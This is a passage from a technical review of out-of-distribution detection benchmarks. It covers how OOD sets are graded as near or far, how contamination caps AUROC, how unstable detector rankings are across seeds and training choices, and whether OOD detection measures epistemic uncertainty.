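| ID data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
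| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, out-of-distribution sets are classed as near or far by what their images show. The near sets show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far sets show digits, textures or scenes, and their images also differ from CIFAR-10's in low-level statistics.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version of the framework, instead defined near sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far sets as also looking obviously different. CIFAR-100 fits this definition of near well because both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, but Tiny ImageNet fits it less well because its images are shrunken photographs from another collection.

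Yang and colleagues count Fashion-MNIST as near to MNIST because the backgrounds are similar, and CIFAR-10 as far. In meaning, though, clothes are as unrelated to handwritten digits as the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are. Under the cut-off of Keshtmand and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST is far from MNIST.

SVHN looks very different from MNIST, but it has the same ten classes, so the two datasets are close in meaning. Yang and colleagues require that OOD images have no labels in common with the training data. By that rule, SVHN is not OOD for a classifier trained on MNIST, but in-distribution data with a covariate shift. It is far-OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has no digit classes.

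Near and far labels based on content don't reliably predict how hard a set is to detect. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the maximum softmax probability detects far sets better than near ones for CIFAR-10, as expected, with average AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.880. For CIFAR-100, the order reverses, with 0.778 on the far sets and 0.803 on the near ones. Keshtmand and colleagues found a similar reversal for an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, using a score based on how densely training images surround the input in feature space. It reached 0.726 on CIFAR-10, a near set, but only 0.646 on MNIST, a far one.

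The reversal is larger for outlier exposure, a method that trains the classifier on extra images as examples of OOD data. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 0.883 on the near sets and 0.814 on the far ones. The extra images come from ImageNet and mostly show objects, which may be why they help more with other objects than with digits and textures.

### Grading by observed difficulty

ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so almost any photograph is related to one of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore groups ImageNet's OOD sets by how well existing detectors perform on them. It then cites the large AUROC gap between the groups as evidence that they differ in difficulty for all detectors.

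That reasoning is circular, because the labels were based on how well detectors had done. The labels summarize past results fairly, but nobody measured how closely the OOD images resemble the training data, so the labels can't support the claim that this resemblance is why detectors struggle with them.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) retracts a finding that had this flaw. An earlier version compared a detector trained with labelled OOD examples to one trained without them, across several datasets. It reported that the gap between the two grew as the OOD data came nearer, with a correlation of −0.79 between gap and distance. But it measured distance with an unsupervised detection score, so the same quantity entered both the distance and the gap. When Balachandran computed distance in a separate network that played no part in detection, the correlation was −0.035.

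Difficulty also depends on the detector. Keshtmand and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without labels and tested it on MNIST. With the same network and images, the AUROC was 0.462 using the density score and 0.988 using the Mahalanobis score. Grading by difficulty would therefore class MNIST as extremely near under the first score and extremely far under the second.

Averaging over many detectors makes such a grade less erratic, but individual detectors can still do worse on the far sets. On a 200-class version of ImageNet that uses the same OOD sets, the feature-based method RankFeat has an AUROC of 0.569 on the near sets and 0.382 on the far ones. The labels can also change. Yang and colleagues kept iNaturalist and OpenImage-O out of ImageNet's far group, but *OpenOOD v1.5* moved both into it.

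Park and colleagues appear to offer independent support for the grouping. They measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it changes as the network's weights change, and found that it generally rises from ID data to near-OOD to far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, however, how much it rises from near to far depends on the measure. The largest curvature in any direction is 3.4 times higher for the far sets than for the near ones, while the total over all directions is only about 2% higher. On ImageNet, the trend partly follows from the grouping itself, because the far sets are the ones that are easy to detect and curvature helps to detect OOD images.

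### Trained classes in the OOD set

The closer an OOD class is to a training class, the more debatable it is whether it is OOD at all. CIFAR-100 includes wolves, leopards and pickup trucks. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a wolf "dog" is wrong according to the class lists, though dogs are domesticated wolves. Whether the mistake matters depends on the use. It would matter to a sheep farmer monitoring a fence by camera, but not to someone sorting holiday photographs. Leopards are more clearly OOD, since few people would call "cat" the right answer, while pickup trucks are again borderline.

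Tiny ImageNet and Places365 have a plainer problem. Some of their images undeniably show trained classes, such as the Tiny ImageNet cats described earlier. This is contamination, and it limits the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose that a share c of the OOD set really shows trained classes and that the detector scores those images exactly like ID images. A contaminated image then outscores a random ID image half the time. If A is the AUROC on the genuine OOD images, the AUROC on the whole set is

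(1 − c) · A + c/2,

which is at most 1 − c/2, because A can't exceed 1. With 10% contamination, the best possible AUROC is 0.95.

Yang and colleagues removed the overlapping images that earlier work had identified. The table shows how many there were and what the ceiling would have been with them included.

| ID data | OOD set | Images removed | Share of test set | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
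| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 1,207 of 10,000 | 12% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 2,502 of 10,000 | 25% | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 1,305 of about 36,500 | 3.6% | 0.98 |

*OpenOOD v1.5* gives 1,203 instead of 1,207 for CIFAR-10 and keeps the figure of 1,305 for Places365. Places365 is labelled far because it contains scenes, but some of its images had to be removed because scenes can include CIFAR's classes, such as a car in a photograph of a street.

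The low scores on CIFAR-100 come mostly from classes that are undisputedly OOD, not from contamination. Each class has 100 of the 10,000 test images, so if wolves, leopards and pickup trucks all count as ID, c is 3% and the ceiling is 0.985. With the density score, Keshtmand and colleagues' ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.883 on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100. Solving the formula for A gives 0.895 on the other 97 classes.

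Contamination can raise FPR@95 far more than it lowers AUROC, and the size of the effect depends on which images count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD images as positive, so the threshold has to catch 95% of the OOD set. If 10% of that set is contaminated, a perfect detector has to flag all the genuine OOD images and half of the contaminated ones. It scores the contaminated images like ID images, so it also flags half of the ID data, and its FPR@95 is 50%. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, so the threshold accepts 95% of the ID data. The same detector then misses 95% of the contaminated images, or 9.5% of the OOD set, which makes its FPR@95 9.5%.

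Contamination can cause a worse detector to outscore a better one. A detector that correctly accepts Tiny ImageNet's cats can't score above 0.94, but one that scores the contaminated images differently from ordinary ID images can exceed that ceiling. For instance, a detector that reacts to traces of shrinking will flag the cats along with the rest of Tiny ImageNet and might reach 0.99.

Both versions of OpenOOD credit the list of overlapping images to a 2021 project on "semantically coherent" OOD detection, also led by Jingkang Yang. That project counts an image of a trained class as ID whichever dataset it comes from. Deleting such images from the OOD set stops rewarding a detector for flagging them, while relabelling them as ID goes further and penalises it, much as full-spectrum evaluation penalises a detector for flagging blurred images.

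The problem is worse for ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes, and fewer photographs show none of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues audited the common OOD test sets in 2023 and, by Balachandran's account, found that more than half of the images in some sets contained objects from ID classes. A detector that scores those images like ID data cannot reach an AUROC of 0.75 on such a set. In response, they built NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-selected images, which *OpenOOD v1.5* now uses as one of ImageNet's two near sets.

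### A trained class used as the OOD set

Balachandran found an extreme form of contamination while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a network at random, records how the features change, and flags documents whose changes are unlike those of the training documents. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance.

The network had trained on memos, and the documents used to define normal behaviour for the detector also included memos. In the ceiling formula, c was 100%, so the best AUROC would have been 0.5 if the detector had scored memos like the other documents. The actual AUROC was even lower because memos looked more typical than the average ID test document. After Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Simpler scores also improved, from 0.555 to 0.937 for the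 Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest neighbours.

A linear classifier trained with labels had separated the memos perfectly all along. Balachandran turned this contrast into a test that doesn't require retraining the network. It flags a benchmark if a classifier with access to the OOD labels reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 but the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores stays below 0.65. On image networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. It missed CIFAR-10's cats on both network types, because the detectors ranked cats as somewhat unusual even when cats were in the data that defined normal.

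Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs (four networks with six OOD sets each). It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and only barely, with values of 0.953 and 0.635. This pair had no leak, but it is hard for any detector because CIFAR-10's broad classes fall among CIFAR-100's finer ones. A different type of network passed on the same two datasets.

The audit is reassuring only about whether the OOD class was left in the data used to fit the detector. It doesn't check whether the OOD images show trained classes. STL-10, a set of object photographs, passed as OOD data for CIFAR-10 although nine of its ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes. Its classes are equally large, so c is 90% and the ceiling is 0.55 for a detector that scores the shared classes the same way in both datasets. The best scores were 0.77 and 0.80, so the detectors must have been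 separating STL-10's cats and ships from CIFAR-10's, presumably by how the photographs look.

### Grading classes for a scene classifier

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, decided class by class what counts as OOD. Their classifier recognises Places365 scenes, and the OOD images come mainly from ImageNet. Most users would be satisfied if the classifier labelled a photograph of a mountain tent "campsite", but in a test that treats all of ImageNet as OOD, the photograph should be rejected.

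They first removed the 32 classes that the two datasets share. Matching names was unreliable because "shoe shop" and "shoe_shop" counted as different classes, as did "carousel" and "carrousel". They then used WordNet to measure how closely each ImageNet class is related to the scenes, averaging three measures based on the paths between concepts. Depending on the cut-off, 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes counted as in-distribution.

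WordNet captures category relations well, such as a cottage being a kind of house, but captures poorly which objects belong in which scenes, such as beds in bedrooms. Recalcati and colleagues therefore also labelled the classes by hand and counted 356 ImageNet classes as ID, including objects typical of a scene in the training set. These hand-labelled tests add images from SUN397, a second scene dataset, in two versions that differ in how closely its classes must match a training scene to count as ID.

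The table gives AUROCs for three of the six methods tested. The one-class model is a separate detector fitted to the network's internal features.

| OOD test for the Places365 classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | One-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet without shared classes | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| WordNet, 56 classes as ID | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
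| WordNet, 140 classes as ID | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Hand labels, strict | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.675 |
| Hand labels, lenient | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.684 |

Moving more classes to the ID side on the basis of their WordNet labels lowered the scores. It should have raised them if the network found those classes familiar, which suggests that these detectors don't respond to relatedness in WordNet. The maximum logit did better with the hand labels, but partly because of the SUN397 images. These make up more than half of the ID data in those tests and are probably easy to accept, since most of them show the same scenes as Places365. Recalcati and colleagues also suspect that some of the hand labels reward the network's biases. For example, the network tends to classify pets as "veterinarian office", whatever the background.

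The choice of test also changes which method looks best. The one-class model is the best of the six methods on SVHN and on every test that relies on shared names or WordNet, but the worst with either version of the hand labels.

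## How stable the rankings of methods are

In the tests of the scene classifier, changing the OOD set moved the one-class model from best of six to worst. Retraining the network can also change a ranking, even when the test stays the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 many times, changing one detail at a time, and ran seven detectors on each network.

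The three detectors that use the logits are the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit (MaxLogit) and the free energy, −log Σ exp(z_k), which is close to minus the largest logit when one logit dominates. The other four use the features and are the nearest-neighbour distance, the Mahalanobis score and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely training images surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

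### Ten seeds

Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The AUROCs below are in percent, and "place" gives each detector's best and worst rank among the seven.

| Detector | SVHN, mean ± SD | SVHN, highest minus lowest | SVHN, place | CIFAR-100, mean ± SD | CIFAR-100, place |
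|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 50.02 | 1 to 7 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 4 to 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 23.01 | 4 to 7 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 4 to 6 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 82.96 ± 7.03 | 27.81 | 1 to 4 | 60.15 ± 3.82 | 4 to 6 |
| LOF, cosine | 70.80 ± 6.30 | 22.39 | 6 to 7 | 57.76 ± 3.38 | 4 to 7 |
| Maximum softmax | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 3.28 | 1 to 3 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 3 |
| MaxLogit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 4.76 | 1 to 5 | 87.74 ± 0.42 | 2 |
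| Free energy | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 4.77 | 2 to 6 | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 1 |

On SVHN, the nearest-neighbour detector came first with some seeds and last with others. Its AUROC varied by 50.02 points across seeds, and since AUROC can't exceed 100, its worst run was below 50, which is worse than guessing. Most of the runs may have been fine, since nine runs at about 82 and one at 32 would give the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation. But a researcher who trains only one network can't tell whether its run was one of the bad ones.

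Published differences between detectors are much smaller than this. Szyc and colleagues list the best and second-best detectors from the first version of OpenOOD, with gaps of 0.1 to 2.5 points between them. The gap is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 against the far sets, which include SVHN, while even the steadiest detector in the table has a standard deviation of 1.09 on SVHN.

The rankings were too consistent to support their further claim that one could get almost any order of the detectors by choosing the seed. On SVHN, the maximum softmax probability was always in the top three, and the cosine LOF always placed sixth or lower. On CIFAR-100, the three logit detectors took the first three places in the same order every time.

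### Other details of training

"ResNet" isn't an exact description of a network either, because several public versions adapt it to small images in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three of them on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN:

| ResNet variant | Accuracy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 94.50 | 92.54 | 91.29 | 89.44 | 88.99 |
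| Type 1 | 93.64 | 93.61 | 90.07 | 85.32 | 80.05 |
| Type 2 | 92.91 | 88.94 | 89.69 | 76.60 | 70.13 |

MaxLogit varies by almost 19 points across the variants, while accuracy varies by 1.6. Each variant has only one network, so chance in training could explain some of the variation in MaxLogit. But MaxLogit varies by less than five points across the ten seeds, so the architecture probably matters a lot.

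The ranking of detectors can also depend on when training stops. Szyc and colleagues saved the network after every epoch and ran the detectors on each saved copy. Late in training, accuracy hardly changed, but the AUROCs on SVHN fluctuated enough to change the ranking. With the other CIFAR dataset as OOD data, they fluctuated less and the ranking stayed the same.

They also pooled the training and test images and split them again at random ten times. Four different detectors each came first on SVHN in at least one split. Most benchmarks use the official split, so published results rarely show this variation, but it can affect anyone who collects their own data and has to choose a split.

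Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, had some of the largest effects. Across six augmentation settings, four detectors each ranked first on SVHN at least once. The free energy scored 29.08 with MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and 93.45 with random cropping and padding. Accuracy varied from 84% to 95%, so in this case it would give a reader some warning that the networks differed.

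SVHN has far more images than the CIFAR-10 test set, so researchers who want equal numbers have to pick a subset, but which subset they pick makes little difference. Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 OOD images at random 100 times, and no detector's AUROC moved by more than 1.5 points. Ten thousand images are enough to measure a given network quite precisely, but results vary from one network to another.

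### Why accuracy stays put

Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability to the difference between telling classes apart and describing them. A classifier only needs boundaries between the classes, and retraining produces boundaries that work about equally well. The feature-based detectors must estimate how the training images are distributed in feature space, which is much harder. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each class has 5,000 training images in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, where a covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries.

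A shortage of data for modelling the features fits the seed experiment, where the feature-based detectors varied most. It also fits the random splits of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, where the standard deviations were about 3 to 6 points for the feature-based detectors and about 0.5 or less for the logit detectors. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the logit detectors were less stable across the three ResNet variants. Their ranges on SVHN were 13 to 19 points, against less than five for every feature-based detector. The paper also includes a text classifier, trained on news articles with eight different seeds and tested on science and technology stories as OOD data. In that experiment, the range was 35.68 points for the maximum softmax probability and 14.76 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

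Part of the reason may be that training doesn't constrain how a network represents out-of-distribution images. The loss on CIFAR-10 depends only on the network's outputs for images of animals and vehicles, so two networks can agree on all of those and still respond very differently to the house numbers in SVHN. That would affect logits as well as features, though these experiments don't test it.

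### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging over seeds helps, but the number of runs needed depends on the detectors and how one compares them. On SVHN, the maximum softmax probability beats the nearest-neighbour detector by 8.93 points on average. If the two averages came from separate sets of ten networks, the standard error of the difference would be √((14.89² + 1.09²)/10), or 4.7 points, so the gap would be less than two standard errors. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 220 networks for each detector.

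Comparing both detectors on the same networks can take far fewer networks than testing each on different ones, because the difference between their scores varies much less than either score. The same is true of two methods run on the same UCI splits. On CIFAR-100, the free energy beat MaxLogit on all ten networks, although its average lead was only 0.03 points and both had standard deviations of 0.42.

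However, someone who deploys a detector usually deploys one network, so they might sensibly prefer a detector that always scores about 75 to one that averages 77 but sometimes does worse than guessing. Szyc and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals from several training runs, but concede that this takes a lot of computation for large models.

A ranking can also repeat with every seed and still not hold for other networks or datasets. When MobileNet, a smaller network, was trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MaxLogit beat the free energy with all ten seeds. The order was reversed when CIFAR-10 was the training set and CIFAR-100 the OOD set, and more seeds would only confirm both orders.

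### Rankings across dataset pairs

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, looked for such reversals on a larger scale. They trained the same type of ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, then combined these datasets with seven OOD sets into 16 pairs, leaving out those with overlapping classes. In the main experiment, they set the detectors' parameters without using any OOD images.

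The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets, but on only three with a tenth of the training data. The number of pairs on which it beat the maximum softmax probability fell from 14 to seven. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Their own method avoids the matrix by measuring plain distances to training images. With little data, it beat the Mahalanobis score on ten pairs but lost to ODIN on 13.

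In these counts, a win by 0.001 is worth the same as a win by 0.2. The 16 pairs are also far from independent, because they involve only three training sets. Still, small random differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 12 to three.

Two artificial examples in the same paper show why neither type of detector could be best everywhere. Each has two training classes in a plane, and a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier both get every ID test point right. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the classes. In one example, the OOD points lie far from both the boundary and all the training points. The linear classifier is more confident about them than about the ID points, so the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the closest training point has an AUROC of 1.

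In the other example, the OOD points lie near the boundary, with a few stray training points close by. The softmax score has an AUROC of 1, and the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325. Which detector does better depends on where the OOD points are, and retraining would not change that. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should study narrower ones. The examples support that conclusion, but they don't show how narrow a problem has to be before its rankings become stable.

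### Tuning on the OOD set

ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and changes each pixel by a small amount. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) chose the temperature and the size of the change separately for each OOD set. It held out 1,000 of the set's images, tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of change, kept the combination with the lowest FPR@95, and reported results on the remaining images.

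With a DenseNet (another type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax probability missed 34.7% of the cropped TinyImageNet images, and ODIN missed 4.3%. The softmax baseline has no settings to tune, so it could not benefit from the held-out images. The gain also depended heavily on the network. With a Wide ResNet of similar accuracy, the miss rate fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

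*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the search produces a different value for the pixel change for each OOD set, and replaces it with one that needs no OOD data. A deployed detector can't use a different setting for each kind of OOD image, because the kind isn't known in advance. Liang and colleagues had earlier written that the choice of tuning set "appears to be unimportant", and the results of Tajwar and colleagues partly support this. With full training sets, ODIN beat the softmax baseline on 14 of 16 pairs whether or not it was tuned on OOD images. With a tenth of the training data, tuning on OOD images raised its wins from 13 to 16.

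Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets, called OD-test:

1. Train the network on the first dataset.
2. Use the second dataset as practice OOD data to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Measure how accurately the detector separates test images of the first dataset from images of a third.
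4. Repeat this for all suitable combinations and average the results.

An ordinary classifier trained to tell the first dataset from the second was nearly perfect on new images from those two. On a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A test with only two datasets can therefore give an excellent score to a detector that has learned little more than what one particular OOD set looks like. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

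Accuracy is a stricter measure than AUROC here, since a detector can rank the images well and still lose accuracy because the second dataset led to the wrong threshold. A deployed detector would have the same problem. But the protocol depends on the second and third datasets differing in relevant ways. If both consist of photographs shrunk by the same crude method, a detector can learn to detect the shrinking on one and score well on the other by doing the same.

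The detector that Ray proposed in 2026 uses SVHN for both calibration and testing. Ray argues that this avoids leakage because the calibration and test images don't overlap. The detector could still learn from the calibration images what house numbers look like in general, though this may have made little difference here. In the ablation table, the AUROC on SVHN is 0.922 for a version calibrated only on noise and 0.916 for the version that also used SVHN. Ray writes that the AUROC falls to 0.891 without SVHN, but the table lists that figure for CIFAR-100.

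Ray's main finding is that removing CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together, raised the average AUROC from 0.9366 to 0.9483, but this gain of 0.0117 comes from a single seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by about as much as the reported gain. Ray didn't rerun the version without CenterLoss with other seeds. Doing so would help to show whether CenterLoss lowers AUROC, but it wouldn't remove any advantage from training on SVHN, because every run would have it.

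### Scores near the ceiling

Differences between methods shrink as AUROC approaches 1. Salhab and colleagues' 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.003 above the nearest competitors. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, one image with a higher outlier score than every SVHN image lowers the AUROC by 1/10,000, so about 30 such images would account for the whole gap, even if more seeds showed that it was not due to chance.

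Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, cite a method that had already reached 100% on this pair. They argue that AUROC also hides differences between high-scoring detectors, and compare two imaginary models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN to illustrate this. Model 2 has the better AUROC (99.0% against 98.5%) and the better FPR@95 (4.0% against 7.2%). But model 1 separates the two datasets' scores more widely, so small changes to its threshold affect its results less.

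Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for OOD scores between 0 and 1. It averages two areas, one under the share of ID images flagged and one under the share of OOD images missed, as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. An ID image with a score of 0.3 gets flagged at all thresholds below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to its area. The formula therefore reduces to

AUTC = ½ · (mean ID score) + ½ · (1 − mean OOD score).

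A lower AUTC is better, and 50% means that the two mean scores are equal. Model 1's AUTC of 20.9% corresponds to mean scores 0.58 apart, and model 2's 27.1% to mean scores 0.46 apart.

AUTC depends only on the mean scores, so it changes with their scale. In the earlier example, with ID scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and OOD scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, AUTC is 0.30. Dividing all six scores by 100 raises it to 0.498, almost the value for an uninformative detector, although the scores keep their order and an operator could divide the threshold by 100 too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the result. This sensitivity to scale makes AUTC a doubtful way to break ties between methods whose scores have different natural scales.

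Their other recommendation, to use one threshold for all OOD sets, is more convincing. They tested ODIN and SNGP, a network designed to become less certain as inputs get farther from the training data, both trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many OOD images each method missed when the threshold was set to flag 5% of ID images.

| OOD set | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, missed | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, missed |
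|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the SVHN images at this threshold, although its AUROC was 0.899. Liang and colleagues did not include SVHN among the OOD sets in their main experiments.

### Duplicates and wrong labels in CIFAR

All of these tests also inherit some of CIFAR's faults. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for test images that are copies or near-copies of other images. They used a network's features to find the closest training image for each test image, and one person then inspected the pairs. They found 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images with duplicates in the training set. Including duplicates within the test sets, the totals are 3.25% and about 10% of the test images. Most are versions of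 the same photograph with, say, different colours or a small shift, rather than exact copies.

A ResNet's error rate was 0% on the duplicated CIFAR-10 images and 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images and retested six architectures. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking changed only on CIFAR-10, where two networks with original error rates of 3.89% and 3.90% swapped places.

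The work on duplicate images in CIFAR tested classification, not OOD detection, but the effect on AUROC can be bounded. Suppose a share d of the ID test images are duplicates of training images, and all of them look more familiar than any OOD image. If A is the AUROC on the other ID images, the overall AUROC is (1 − d)A + d, an increase of d(1 − A). For CIFAR-10 with A = 0.90, the increase is at most 0.003. For CIFAR-100 with A = 0.80, it is at most 0.018, which is larger than several published gaps between methods. The effect may differ between methods, because a duplicate's distance to the closest training image is nearly zero, while its distance to the fiftieth closest may be normal.

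Test sets also contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. It estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. However, removing or correcting the errors did not change the rankings of the models.

A wrong class label in the test set usually doesn't affect OOD detection results. The only label the AUROC uses is whether an image comes from CIFAR-10, and a cat labelled "dog" is still in-distribution. The NLL is more sensitive. If 1% of the test labels were wrong and a model gave each of those labels a probability of 0.001, they would add 0.069 to its average NLL. The deep ensemble in Ray's comparison has an NLL of 0.157 on CIFAR-10, so a 1% error rate could account for a large part of a good model's score. Retraining with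 new seeds wouldn't reduce this effect, because every run is tested on the same wrong labels.

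## Whether detecting another dataset measures uncertainty

Suppose researchers had trained enough networks to settle which method best separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN. They would still have to decide what that method is good at. The usual answer is epistemic uncertainty. According to Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, who introduce a library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, researchers most often use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning goes:

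1. A model lacks knowledge of inputs unlike its training data, so its epistemic uncertainty about them should be high.
2. A method that estimates epistemic uncertainty well will therefore give OOD inputs higher scores than ID inputs.
3. So the method with the higher AUROC on SVHN estimates epistemic uncertainty better.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. They imply that good uncertainty estimates produce a high AUROC, but a high AUROC can have other causes. For example, compressed file size reaches an AUROC of 0.923 on this pair, although a compressor learns nothing about CIFAR-10's classes.

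AUROC also leaves out much of what people want from an uncertainty estimate, because it compares ID images only with OOD images. Randomly shuffling a detector's scores among the CIFAR-10 test images would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the scores would no longer show which of those images the classifier is likely to get wrong.

### The best detector and the best estimate of reducible error

The premises have problems too, and these are easiest to see by asking what a perfect score would look like for each purpose. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, work this out for several tasks. For OOD detection, the answer comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. If p_id(x) is the density of the ID data and p_ood(x) that of the OOD data, the best detector flags an input when the likelihood ratio

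r(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

exceeds a threshold. One way to see why is to treat false alarms as a budget. Flagging every input like x uses up p_id(x) of the budget and catches p_ood(x) of the OOD data. The best way to spend the budget is to start with the inputs that give the most detections per false alarm, which are those with the highest r(x). No other score catches more OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms, so none can have a higher AUROC.

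The ratio involves neither labels nor a classifier. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, concerns errors in predicting labels. Paplhám and colleagues measure it by the regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true probability of every label. If those true probabilities are p_k and the model predicts q_k, the regret under log loss is

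Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k),

which is zero when the prediction is exactly right. The loss that even the best predictor incurs is the aleatoric part. The usual epistemic score, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy, has a direct connection to this. For a Bayesian model, it equals the regret that the model should expect given its own beliefs about the true probabilities.

An invented example shows how regret and the likelihood ratio can order the same inputs differently. A classifier tells cats from dogs, and two kinds of image both show cats:

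| | Photographs of hairless cats | Cartoons of ordinary cats |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the classifier gives to "cat" | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Regret under log loss | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| Share of the ID data | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of an OOD set of animal cartoons | 0.1% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio with the cartoon set | 0.1 | 100 |
| Share of an OOD set of hairless animals | 5% | 0.01% |
| Likelihood ratio with the hairless set | 5 | 0.1 |

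Regret is higher for the hairless cats, which the classifier gets wrong. But if the OOD set consists of cartoons, the best detector ranks the cartoon cats as far more likely to be OOD. Replacing the OOD set with hairless animals reverses this ranking, although the images and the classifier stay the same. Relabelling all the images as "indoors" or "outdoors" and retraining the classifier would change the regrets but not the ratios.

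Paplhám and colleagues constructed a regression problem with a single input variable in which they could calculate the best scores exactly. In one region the true curve oscillates quickly, in another there are few training points, and in a third the outcomes are noisy. They used each score to select a fifth of the inputs. With the best OOD detector, they selected inputs where training data were sparse, while with regret they selected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong. At most 35% of the inputs selected with at least one of these two scores were selected with both.

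A deployed detector can't compute the likelihood ratio, because nobody knows p_ood in advance. A perfect model of the ID data doesn't make up for that. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. The best detector flags large values, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. A detector that uses the exact ID density and flags low density also flags large negative values, and its AUROC is only 0.855. A badly fitted ID model with a mean far below zero brings the AUROC back up towards 0.921. With OOD data at −2 instead, the same bad fit would score about 0.079.

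### What a classifier learns about unfamiliar inputs

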